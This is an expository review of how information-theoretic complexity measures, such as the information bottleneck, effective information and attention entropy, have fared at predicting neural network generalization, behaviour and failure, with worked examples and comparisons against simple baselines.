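# How well complexity-science measures have predicted the behaviour of artificial neural networks

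## What the measures count and how to judge their record

Complexity science studies systems of many interacting parts, such as brains, ecosystems and economies, whose collective behaviour is hard to work out by studying each part alone. It uses numerical measures of how the parts work together, most of which come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind current image classifiers and chatbots, also consist of many simple interacting parts, and researchers have computed the same measures on them. Some wanted to describe what training does to a network, while others hoped to forecast how well it would perform or where it would fail. A measure can be judged by how often forecasts based on it come true and whether a simpler calculation would have forecast as well.

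### A trained network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the pixels of an image, and the output a score for each label the image could have. The network computes the output through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. The results are called that layer's activations. The weights are the adjustable part of the network, and a large language model has billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples, the training data, and an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to lower the loss. Engineers then check the network on test data, which were not used in training.

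In a feedforward network, activations travel one way, from input to output. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations back into itself at the next time step, so its state depends on its earlier states. Most language models are transformers, which are feedforward networks. Their layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

A network can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on new data. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) defines the generalization gap as the error rate on new data minus the error rate on the training data. A classifier that labels every training image correctly and gets 8% of new images wrong has a gap of 8 percentage points.

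### Entropy and mutual information

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x and p(x) is the probability of each. The unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. Varley (2023), in *Information Theory for Complex Systems Scientists*, explains the idea with dice. A fair die has an entropy of about 2.58 bits, roughly the number of well-chosen yes/no questions it takes to find out which face came up. Suppose a cheat loads the die so that it lands on 2 two-thirds of the time and on each other face one time in fifteen. The entropy drops to about 1.69 bits, because an observer who knows about the loading can usually guess right.

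Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about X, on average, once Y is known. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent, and it comes out the same whichever variable one starts from. Conditional mutual information asks the same question for an observer who already knows a third variable, Z:

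I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

Two logic gates show why the third variable matters. Each gate has two inputs, both fair coin flips that land on 0 or 1. An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, so its output is also 0 or 1 with equal probability and has 1 bit of entropy. Knowing one input doesn't help predict the output, because the output still depends on the other coin flip. The mutual information between either input and the output is therefore 0 bits. Knowing both inputs determines the output, which provides the full 1 bit of information. So I(X₂;Y) is 0 and I(X₂;Y|X₁) is 1.

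An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, this happens a quarter of the time, and the output has an entropy of 0.81 bits. When one input is known to be 0, the output must be 0 and no uncertainty remains. When it is known to be 1, the output equals the other input and 1 bit of uncertainty remains. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so each input alone provides 0.31 bits of information about the output. Both inputs together provide the full 0.81 bits, which is more than the 0.62 bits obtained by adding their separate contributions.

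Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, apply a range of measures to both gates. On XOR, nearly all the measures designed to isolate the joint contribution of the inputs count the whole bit as synergy, meaning information available only from the inputs taken together. On AND, the measures disagree. One method subtracts the two single-input values from the total and gives 0.19 bits of synergy. Another, partial information decomposition, counts the 0.31 bits as redundancy, meaning information that each input carries on its own, and so gives 0.5 bits of synergy. Timme and colleagues decline to call either one correct, because the field never settled what "synergy" should mean. The choice of definition more than doubles the answer on a gate with only four possible input states, so it could also matter when someone reports the synergy of a language model.

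### How the measures came to networks

Neuroscientists were asking about synergy long before anyone looked for it in chatbots. They wanted to know whether two neurons responding to the same stimulus carry the same information or together carry information that neither carries alone. *Shared Information* (2012), a study of how to split information among several sources, treats this question as a motivating case. Ordinary correlation is a poor tool for detecting synergy because it measures linear relationships between pairs of variables, and XOR has no such relationships.

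Information theory also needs only probabilities, so it applies to any kind of part. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, make this the reason for analysing brains and artificial systems in one framework. A spike train, a voltage and the activation of an artificial unit can all go into the same formula. (Getting the probabilities is another matter: Wibral and colleagues warn that simply counting frequencies in a finite sample almost always biases the result.)

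The same indifference is also a weakness. Varley reports that Shannon complained in the 1950s that information theory had become a bandwagon, with researchers applying it in fields where it did not belong. Varley thinks its later spread was justified, because he sees it as a theory of inference in general, with communication as one special case. But a count of bits does not show what the information is about or whether the system uses it. A layer can share many bits with an image's label while later layers ignore most of them. A measure therefore has to be judged by how well it has predicted what networks do.

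The table lists the main families that researchers have tried on networks.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information between layers and data | A layer's activations, with the inputs or labels behind them | Bits the layer shares with the input or the label |
| Effective information (EI) | A layer, with uniformly random states as its input | Bits the layer's output shares with that random input |
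| Integrated information (Φ, several versions) | A system's cause-effect structure or its dynamics, and a rule for cutting it into parts | How much the system loses at its weakest cut |
| Transfer entropy (TE) | The histories of two units | Bits by which one unit's past improves the forecast of the other's next state |
| Partial information decomposition (PID) | Two or more sources and a target | Redundant, unique and synergistic bits |
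| O-information | A set of variables, with no target | One number, positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does |
| Ψ (emergence criterion) | A summary variable and the single parts, over time | How well the summary predicts its own future, minus the sum of what each part predicts about it |

### Three targets and five rungs of evidence

One might want such a measure to predict three things. The first is behaviour, meaning what a network will output or what an agent it controls will do, particularly on inputs unlike those in training. The second is generalization, which is usually a single figure for the whole network, such as its test accuracy or generalization gap. The third is failure, meaning which inputs the network will get wrong or which conditions will break it. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that anticipating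 failures before they appear in behaviour is one of the main things an account of a network's internals could add to ordinary benchmarks. Success at predicting one of the three implies less about the others than one might expect. For example, a measure that ranks a hundred networks by test accuracy may be useless for finding the images that the best of them gets wrong.

For each target, the evidence can reach any of five rungs:

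1. The measure changes during training.
2. The measure correlates with performance.
3. The measure predicts cases that nobody used to find the relationship.
4. The measure beats a named baseline, a cheaper or simpler quantity that could do the same job.
5. Acting on what the measure picks out changes the network as predicted.

A change in a measure during training is weak evidence, because training alters almost any number computed from a network's weights. Correlation is stronger evidence, but it can easily mislead. Jiang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varying seven settings such as depth, width and learning rate, and checked how well more than 40 measures ranked the networks by generalization gap. A score of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they show no agreement. They also considered a hypothetical measure that captures a network's depth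 perfectly but guesses at random between networks of equal depth. It would score 0.362 in their experiments, which looks respectable, but only because depth affected the generalization gap. When they compared only networks that differed in a single setting, and averaged over the settings, its score fell to 0.11.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, avoided that problem in a small setting. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Every training string was compatible with two rules: accept if the numbers of opening and closing brackets match, or accept only if the brackets also nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. New strings such as ")(", with matching numbers in the wrong order, showed which rule each network had learned. Using only familiar strings,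 Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that distinguished positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones from positions where they had not. Networks with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the new strings. The link held within both the two-layer and the three-layer networks, so depth does not explain it, and the attention patterns improved on a forecast from the training settings alone. The study therefore provides evidence about behaviour on the third and fourth rungs.

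Li and colleagues then used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. In networks whose heads attended to the out-of-order positions in the new strings, accuracy under the nesting rule fell, as expected. In networks whose heads attended to the well-ordered positions, accuracy rose. The second kind of head was therefore associated with the nesting rule across the population, even though it reduced accuracy under that rule within each network. This shows that a measure can predict behaviour well and still be a poor guide to what to change.

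An ablation with no effect is also weak evidence that a part was doing nothing. In the same experiment, ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly related. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a general reason why an ablation can have no effect, which is that networks often contain several pathways that would each suffice for the same behaviour, so when one is removed the others compensate.

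Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish correlation from intervention using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If activations in some layer correlate with refusal, a researcher may say that those activations can be used to predict refusal. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may say that intervening on that layer works under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that this is the only refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold when users try new ways to get around refusal. On this scheme, the first four rungs normally provide evidence of association, and only the last provides evidence of intervention.

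The last rung includes the words "as predicted" because damaging some part of a network will often make something worse. Lee and colleagues point out that many interventions on network features disturb several behaviours at once, or work on one input and fail on a similar one. To meet this standard, researchers must have used the measure to predict beforehand what would change and in which direction.

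### The usual baselines

For whole networks, the obvious alternatives to complexity-science measures are weight norm and validation loss. Weight norm is the overall size of the weights, for instance the square root of the sum of their squares, and takes almost no compute. Validation loss is the loss on a batch of data held back from training. It is hard to beat as a predictor because it directly estimates performance on new data. Jiang and colleagues didn't allow their measures to be calculated from validation data, which is a sensible rule for anyone trying to explain generalization. Someone who only wants a forecast, and has data to spare, has no reason to follow that rule.

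For parts of a network, the baselines include layer position (how early or late the part sits), activation size and random choice. Some of these can overlap. *Is Smaller Always Faster?* (2022), on compressing speech transformers, reports that attention heads in higher layers tend to have larger weight norms, to the point that pruning all heads in order of norm would remove one entire layer before any heads in the others. A measure that tracks either layer position or weight norm will then seem to track both.

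A stronger rival is gradient-based importance, the score that *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) used to decide which heads to remove. Multiply the output of head h by a switch m, which is 1 when the head is on and 0 when it is off. The importance of the head is the average size of the slope of the loss L with respect to that switch:

importance(h) = average over inputs of |∂L/∂m|

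One backward pass per input gives this for every head at once, whereas ablating every combination of heads would take too long to be feasible.

Attention entropy is an information measure that applies the entropy formula to the way a head distributes its attention. Heads with low entropy concentrate on a few words and are commonly assumed to matter most. In *Greedy-Gnorm*, Guo and Sheridan (2026) removed heads from four families of language model, using different scores to set the order. Removing heads by their own score, which they built from gradients and recomputed after each removal, preserved more accuracy than removing the same number by attention entropy or at random. With their score, the model BERT was 90.08% accurate with about 20% of its heads left, compared with 96.82% when intact.

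Attention entropy therefore performed worse than gradients as a replacement for them, but it may still be useful as a supplement. Choi, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy Meets Importance*, averaged it with gradient-based importance and report up to 15.2% better model quality than with importance alone. However, they tuned the weight between the two scores for each task and compression level. Since putting nearly all the weight on importance almost reproduces the baseline, this tuning should produce at least a slight gain, so the size of the gain is more informative than its existence.

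The last baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights, put through the same analysis. *Dead Salmons* is named after a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan statistics showed responses to human emotion in a dead salmon. The paper describes a test in which 300 film reviews were fed to a language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the activations could still tell positive reviews from negative ones with some success, because the words themselves carry the sentiment and random layers do not erase it.

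Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations down into features that people can label. They used language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. In many settings, the standard score for how well a label fits its feature was about as high for randomized models as for trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. The entropy of each feature's activity, which measures how widely it is spread over different words and word fragments, distinguished them better. This entropy rose from layer to layer only in the trained models, as their features grew less tied to single words.

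## Mutual information between layers and data: the information bottleneck dispute

A network that tells handwritten 3s from 8s has no use for the thickness of the pen. The information bottleneck, a method that Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, turns this idea into a formula. Let X be the input, Y its label and T a description of the input, such as the activations of one layer. The best description minimizes

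I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term measures how many bits T carries about the input, and the second measures how many it carries about the label. The number β sets the trade-off between them. If β is 5, T may carry up to five extra bits about the input for each extra bit about the label.

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, treated every layer of a deep network as a description T of the input X. Because a network learns from a limited sample, which is a better guide to simple descriptions than to complex ones, they concluded that compression, meaning a loss of information about the input, is necessary for generalization. They also proposed studying networks in the "information plane", a plot with I(X;T), the layer's information about the input, on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y), its information about the label Y, on the vertical axis. Each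 layer is a point that moves up during training if it gains information about the label and left if it compresses.

### The claim that networks fit and then compress

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) drew this plot for a network small enough to examine completely. Its inputs were the 4,096 possible strings of 12 binary digits, and its task was to label each string 0 or 1. The layers narrowed from 12 units to 2. Each hidden unit applied tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To get probabilities, they divided that range into 30 equal bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. They did this for 50 networks with different starting weights.

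The paths through the plane had two parts. For the first few hundred epochs, or passes through the training data, the layers gained information about the label. For thousands of epochs after that, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, which computes each change to the weights from a small random batch of examples. Once a network makes few errors, the differences between these changes outweigh their common direction, and the weights begin to wander. The two researchers argued that this wandering erases irrelevant detail, and they believed that the resulting compression largely explains why deep networks avoid overfitting, or fitting quirks of the training data at the expense of new data.

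One of their own results fits poorly with this. Networks trained on only 5% of the strings also compressed, but lost information about the label as they did so.

### Tests with other activation functions

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested three parts of the claim: that the two phases are general, that compression causes generalization, and that random batches cause compression. They found that none of the three held in general. They first reproduced the 2017 result with the original code, then changed the activation function, the non-linear step in each unit.

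| Activation function | Shape | Compression in the hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| tanh | Levels off at both ends | Yes |
| Softsign | Levels off at both ends, more slowly | Modest |
| ReLU | Zero for negative sums, unlimited for positive ones | No |
| Softplus | A smoothed ReLU | No |
| Linear | A straight line | No |

The same contrast between tanh and ReLU appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. This was a serious problem for the theory because ReLU was commonly used in practice.

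Saxe and colleagues attributed the difference to the binning. Weights tend to grow during training, which pushes the activations of tanh units towards −1 or 1. Eventually most activations fall in the two end bins, and a variable that is nearly always in one of two bins carries only about 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its positive activations over more bins.

Compression also did not reliably predict generalization. The ReLU networks did well on test data without compressing, while tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed even as they overfitted. Neither of two linear networks compressed, yet one generalized acceptably and the other overfitted badly. When Saxe and colleagues computed every weight change from the whole training set instead of random batches, the tanh networks still compressed to a similar degree.

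They did find some support for the intuition behind the theory. In a task with 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, a linear network eventually lost information about the useless inputs. But this happened while it was still fitting the useful ones, and its total information about the input never went through a compression phase.

The argument became heated. *Information Bottleneck* (2021), a study of networks whose activations take a limited set of values, recounts a response on the review site OpenReview that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". But a better estimator would not have settled the dispute, because the true value of I(X;T) in the networks under dispute doesn't change during training.

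### Why the true value is infinite or constant

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, set out the problem for deterministic networks, in which the same input always produces the same activations. The argument for a function such as tanh goes as follows:

1. The definition of mutual information assumes an observer who sees T with perfect precision.
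2. Suppose X is one of N equally likely examples. Two different examples almost never produce exactly the same activations, so the observer can always tell which example went in. I(X;T) is then log₂ N. For the 4,096 strings this is 12 bits, in every layer and at every epoch.
3. Suppose instead that X varies continuously. The activations then vary continuously too, and every further decimal place narrows down the input a little more. There are infinitely many decimal places, so I(X;T) is infinite.

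The value does not depend on the particular weights in either case. But it can be finite and informative if a network adds noise as it runs or can produce only a few distinct activations. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023) also show in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* that ReLU networks have finite values for some continuous inputs.

Binning replaces each activation's exact value with the bin it falls in. The resulting estimate of mutual information does change during training, but it depends on the choice of bins. When Saxe and colleagues used bins as fine as the computer's number format, the estimate for most layers stayed at 12 bits. When they made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of a tanh network that had previously shown it. The usual alternative, adding hypothetical noise to the activations, has the same weakness because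 the estimate depends on the width of the noise.

The choice also means that networks computing the same function can get different scores. If the weights into a linear network's hidden layer are halved and the weights out of it are doubled, its output stays the same for every possible input, so it generalizes exactly as before, but Saxe and colleagues show that its information after adding noise changes. Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, also object that even with a perfect estimator, the score would depend on the data set used to compute it, whereas generalization concerns inputs not yet collected.

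### A worked example with one unit

A single tanh unit, adapted from a model by Goldfeld and colleagues, can show the effect of bin width. The input x is −3, −1, 1 or 3, with equal probability, and the task is to pick out the 3. The unit's activation is tanh(w(x − 2.3)), and the weight w grows during training. Rounding activations to the nearest whole number, tenth or thousandth gives bins that are 1, 0.1 or 0.001 wide.

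| | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation for x = −3 | −0.485 | −0.990 | −1.000 |
| Activation for x = −1 | −0.319 | −0.929 | −1.000 |
| Activation for x = 1 | −0.129 | −0.572 | −0.989 |
| Activation for x = 3 | 0.070 | 0.336 | 0.885 |
| Information, bins 1 wide | 0 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Information, bins 0.1 wide | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Information, bins 0.001 wide | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
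| Information, no bins | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

Four activations in four different bins give 2 bits. If two of them share a bin the figure is 1.5 bits, and if three share one it is 0.81 bits. (The two activations shown as −1.000 differ in the sixth decimal place, which is why the bottom row stays at 2.)

With the widest bins, the unit appears to gain information and never lose any. With bins a tenth as wide, it appears to compress strongly late in training, and with the finest bins, only a little. At all three weights, the activation is positive for 3 and negative for the other inputs, so its sign always gives the right answer and the apparent gains and losses are unrelated to accuracy.

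### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues wanted a version of I(X;T) that did depend on the weights. They added a small amount of random noise to the output of every hidden unit, in both training and use, so that the noise was a real part of the network. This barely reduced performance. Their digit classifiers made about 50 validation errors both with low noise and with none.

They then retrained the 2017 network in this form. Noise turns each activation into a small cloud, and two inputs are hard to tell apart when their clouds overlap. Information about the input rose as the clouds spread out and fell as clouds from the same class gathered into clusters. Binned information in an ordinary network tracks the same spreading and clustering, because tightly clustered activations occupy few bins. The 2017 plots had therefore shown a real change in the geometry of the network's activations,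 while the true mutual information stayed constant.

Clustering wasn't necessary for good performance either. Goldfeld and colleagues trained another version with a constraint on the weights that kept most units away from −1 and 1. The tight clusters and the compression vanished, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% for the version that compressed. That is a small difference on a toy task, but it is the opposite of what the theory predicts. In the version that compressed, the loss on test data also began to rise at around epoch 3,200, while two of the later layers were still compressing.

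On a more realistic digit classifier, binned information failed even as a measure of clustering. The layers had so many units that nearly every image produced its own combination of bins, even with only two bins per unit, so the binned information stayed close to its maximum throughout training. Measuring the distances between activations worked better. After one epoch, the activations for images of the same digit were already closer together in the last two layers than those for images of different digits.

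*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed twenty studies of this kind and similarly concluded that the compression in these plots is often compatible with activations shrinking or clustering. Six of the studies argued against a causal link between compression and generalization, including one that Shwartz-Ziv wrote with a different co-author. Geiger finds the evidence against a causal link more convincing than the evidence for it.

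### Attempts to repair the measure

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, kept the information plane but used estimators that adapt to the activations. Some of their ReLU networks compressed and others did not, depending on the starting weights, and the average over 50 networks showed no clear phases. They also found compression with several activation functions that do not level off at both ends, so the explanation by Saxe and colleagues is incomplete. However, *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports no compression phase in standard image networks, even with tanh. Because the compression phase depends on the estimator, the architecture and the starting weights, it is a poor candidate for a general explanation of deep learning.

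Sliced mutual information is defined as the average, over many random lines, of the mutual information between the label and the activations projected onto each line. Each projection has only one dimension, so there is no need to estimate probabilities across hundreds of units at once. Wongso, Ghosh and Motani (2023), in *Using Sliced Mutual Information to Study Memorization and Generalization*, prove that the measure can reflect geometric properties of the activations that ordinary mutual information cannot, such as the margin, which is roughly the amount of room between the classes. In experiments where some training labels were wrong, they found that all layers began to memorize and that the earlier layers settled down sooner. The proof makes the measure easier to interpret, but it also makes the margin an obvious baseline to compare it against.

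A third repair brings in the weights. A layer can discard nearly everything about its input and still overfit, since it may have learned what to discard by memorizing the training set. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe an earlier counterexample of this kind, which ruled out a proposed guarantee based on I(X;T) alone. They prove a different guarantee, in which the generalization gap is at most roughly

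√[(I(X;T|Y) + I(S;θ)) / n]

leaving out constants and smaller terms. Here n is the number of training examples, S is the training set and θ stands for the weights up to the layer in question. The first quantity is the information that the layer carries about the input beyond what the label would reveal. The second is the information that the weights carry about the training set. A network can keep its gap small by keeping both small, although Kawaguchi and colleagues stress that this is only one way to do it.

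### Neural collapse and the late phase

The most developed recent account starts from geometry and derives the compression from it. Neural collapse is a pattern that often appears late in the training of a classifier. The last hidden layer's activations for each class contract towards a single point, the class mean, and the class means spread out evenly. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, focus on the contraction. They measure it by V, the average squared distance between an activation and its class mean, after rescaling all activations by the size of the largest. If one adds noise of relative size σ to the activations, then

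I(X;T|Y) ≤ V / (2σ²)

with information in nats, each worth 1.44 bits. As each class contracts, the irrelevant information has to fall below an ever lower ceiling. The noise level is still the analyst's choice and still sets the scale, but V can be computed without it.

They also prove that a smaller V lowers an upper bound on the test error, provided the final layer points in the right direction. Compression and good test performance can therefore occur together because both follow from contraction, without either causing the other.

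The theory also explains why the compression comes late. Under some assumptions about the network, the time needed to fit the training data does not depend on weight decay, a penalty that pulls the weights towards zero, but the time needed for the classes to contract is inversely proportional to its strength. In experiments on MNIST, test accuracy rose long after the networks had fitted their training data, a delayed improvement known as grokking. V fell at the same time, and both changes came earlier with stronger weight decay. The estimated irrelevant information fell too, slightly later than V in the runs with the strongest weight decay.

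Mutual information estimates were still unreliable in 2025. Sakamoto and Sato reduced the variables to four dimensions before estimating their mutual information, and some of the estimates were negative, which true mutual information cannot be. They checked the trend with a different measure of statistical dependence. V is an average of squared distances, so it did not need this check.

### Ranking networks

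Kawaguchi and colleagues provide the best evidence that an information measure of this family can predict network behaviour. They trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, varying the architecture, weight decay, batch size, training sample and random seed. They then scored how well each quantity ranked the networks by generalization gap, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking.

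| Quantity | Gap in loss | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T), averaged over layers | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| I(X;T given Y), lowest layer value | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| I(S;θ), whole network | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| I(X;T given Y) + I(S;θ), lowest layer value | 0.86 | 0.76 |

These correlations are high, and the sum suggested by the theory has the highest. But it ranks the networks barely better than the simple average of I(X;T), the quantity at the centre of the original dispute. Its advantage is much clearer in how closely the points follow a straight line. By that measure, for the gap in loss, the sum scores 0.85 and the average 0.21.

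The figures also pool networks with different settings. Jiang and colleagues showed that a measure can score fairly well by tracking one influential setting. Weight decay may plausibly be that setting here, because it changes the size of the weights and so can change any estimate that relies on added noise. Estimating the information in the weights also meant training networks on five different samples of the data, which is far more work than computing validation loss.

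On a smaller task with two-dimensional inputs, Kawaguchi and colleagues did include simple baselines. The linear correlation with the gap in loss was 0.41 for a rescaled version of the sum, −0.03 for the number of weights and −0.09 for the product of the layers' weight norms. The information measure therefore did better than weight norm, which had almost no predictive value on that task.

Their main comparisons include no geometric baseline such as margin or within-class variance. Sakamoto and Sato tracked the variance during training under different amounts of weight decay, but did not use it to rank a large and varied set of networks. The evidence therefore doesn't show that any version of layer information ranks networks better than a geometric baseline. Until someone runs that comparison, it makes more sense to try within-class variance first, because computing it requires no choice of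 bins or noise.

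## Effective information: measuring a layer by injecting noise

Effective information (EI) is the mutual information between a layer's input and output when an experimenter sets the input to uniformly random states. Unlike the information-plane measures, it does not depend on a data set.

Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced EI in 2003 to measure causal influence between parts of a system. The random input is there to rule out coincidence. Two units can rise and fall together because a third drives both. If an experimenter sets one of them at random, the third no longer affects it, and any information about it that reaches the other must have travelled through the connections. Marrow, Michaud and Hoel adapted EI to neural networks in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020). (The preprint lists the first author as Mattsson.)

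### How to compute it

1. Take two neighbouring layers, L₁ and L₂, and cut L₁ off from whatever normally feeds it.
2. Set every unit in L₁ to a random activation, uniform over its range and independent of the other units.
3. Compute the activations of L₂ and record both layers. Repeat this many times.
4. Divide each unit's range into equal bins, so that each layer has a finite number of joint states.
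5. Count how often each state of L₁ occurs with each state of L₂, and compute the mutual information from these frequencies.

For a single connection, EI rises and then falls as the weight grows, because a tiny weight barely changes the output and a huge one pushes it to the end of its range for most inputs. Marrow and colleagues found that EI peaks at a weight of about 2.72 for sigmoid units, which squeeze any number into the range from 0 to 1. The peak is at about 1.31 for tanh and 1 for ReLU. They suggest that the most important weights in a network may therefore be moderate ones, not the largest. They did not remove any weights to test whether this rule works better than judging weights by size.

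The number of bins affects the height of these curves but has little effect on their shape. EI values can therefore be compared only between calculations that use the same bins.

### Sensitivity, degeneracy and the causal plane

Marrow and colleagues split EI into two parts:

sensitivity = the sum of I(i;j) over all connections from a unit i in L₁ to a unit j in L₂, each measured on its own

degeneracy = sensitivity − EI

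They interpret degeneracy as information lost because connections overlap. For example, if several inputs affect the same output, an observer of that output may be unable to tell which input changed. The "causal plane" plots each layer as a point, with degeneracy against sensitivity. EI is zero on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A layer that moves parallel to the diagonal keeps the same EI.

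Layers built from logic gates show how the subtraction behaves. A gate needs a value on both inputs, so these calculations give the second input random values while measuring the connection from the first.

| Layer | EI (bits) | Sensitivity (bits) | Degeneracy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND gate | 0.81 | 0.62 | −0.19 |
| XOR gate | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| One input copied to two outputs | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The XOR gate and the copied input, side by side | 2 | 2 | 0 |
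| Two inputs, each wired to its own output | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Degeneracy is negative for both gates because their inputs act jointly on the output, and positive for the copied input because the sum counts the same bit twice. But the copying loses no information, since the input can be reconstructed perfectly from either copy. In the fourth layer, the joint effect and the duplication cancel out, so the layer has the same position in the causal plane as two plain wires.

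Marrow and colleagues do not discuss negative degeneracy, but they do interpret the sign of a closely related quantity. Integrated information (Φ) in its usual form is zero for any feedforward network, so they defined a substitute:

φ_feedforward = EI − EI_parts

EI_parts is also a sum over single connections, measured while all the inputs vary at random. For the layers in the table it equals the sensitivity column, so φ_feedforward is the negative of degeneracy. Marrow and colleagues take a positive φ_feedforward to mean that a layer's joint effects are mostly informative, and a negative one that they are mostly noisy. This seems right for XOR, which scores +1, but the copied input scores −1 and so counts as noisy even though it contains no noise.

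Sensitivity and EI_parts can differ because sensitivity treats each connection as if the rest of the network were absent. For a gate, this can be done by holding the other input at 0. Each input to XOR then determines the output completely, so sensitivity rises from 0 to 2 bits and degeneracy changes from −1 to +1, which makes XOR look redundant instead of cooperative.

### The 2020 experiments

Marrow and colleagues followed EI through training on two tasks. For Iris, a data set of flower measurements, they used a network with layers of 4, 5, 5 and 3 units. For MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, they made the calculation feasible by shrinking the images from 28×28 pixels to 5×5 and keeping only the digits 0 to 4. This network had layers of 25, 6, 6 and 5 units, with 216 weights. They trained each network three times from different starting weights and used ten million noise samples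 for each calculation of EI. The main experiments used sigmoid units, and versions with tanh and ReLU gave broadly similar results.

The networks had to be this small because the number of joint states grows exponentially with layer width. In the supplement to the preprint, Marrow and colleagues describe the full EI as much harder to compute than EI_parts. In a test with 8 bins per unit, the estimate of full EI levelled off by ten million samples in layers no more than 6 units wide. With 8 bins, six units have 262,144 joint states, but 25 input pixels have about 4 × 10²². Marrow and colleagues report that ten million samples were enough for their networks. With 8 bins, though, almost every input state sampled in the first layer of the digit network would occur only once. Direct counting would then never find two different outputs for the same input state, and the estimate would equal the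 entropy of the binned output. Such an estimate can level off as samples accumulate and still be too high.

Marrow and colleagues compared the curves by eye and found that EI changed most when the loss fell fastest. When the networks began to overfit and performance on the training and test data diverged, EI was generally flat in all layers.

In the causal plane, the layers of the digit network moved more and ended up further apart than those of the Iris network. Hidden and output layers often gained sensitivity first and degeneracy later. The digit network also developed more φ_feedforward. Marrow and colleagues attribute these differences to the tasks, since digits are harder to classify than flowers. But the digit network also had more than three times as many weights, and EI and sensitivity can both grow with the number of connections. Separating the effect of the task from the effect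 of size would require training networks of the same shape on both tasks.

They also changed the depth of the digit network. With one hidden layer, that layer moved a good deal. With five, all of them barely moved. Both versions trained as accurately as the original, so a network can perform well without its hidden layers moving in the plane. Marrow and colleagues conclude that the added layers were redundant. A measure that found redundant layers would be useful, because engineers could save compute by removing them. But all five layers barely moved, so the lack of movement doesn't identify which ones could be removed. They did not test this directly by removing layers from the trained network.

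### What EI has to do with generalization

The case for using EI to study generalization is based on this independence from any data set. A network's response to any input, familiar or new, depends on its weights, connections and activation functions, which stay the same whatever the data. Marrow and colleagues conclude that generalization must, by definition, be a function of this causal structure. They hypothesize that generalization improves when layers take on different positions in the causal plane.

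The first part of the argument applies equally to any other property of the weights, including weight norm. It also doesn't take the correct answers into account. Swapping the output units for 3 and 4 in a trained digit classifier makes it label 3s as 4s and 4s as 3s. EI, sensitivity and degeneracy don't change, because mutual information doesn't depend on how the units are labelled. Two networks can therefore occupy the same points in the causal plane and have very different test accuracy.

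The experiments do not fill this gap, because Marrow and colleagues did not rank any networks by test error or compare EI with a baseline. They showed only that EI changes during training, which is the first of the five rungs. EI also stayed flat throughout overfitting, the one period in which generalization clearly diverged from training performance. Validation loss would have shown that divergence. And if EI mainly shows when a network is learning fastest, the training loss shows the same thing without extra computation.

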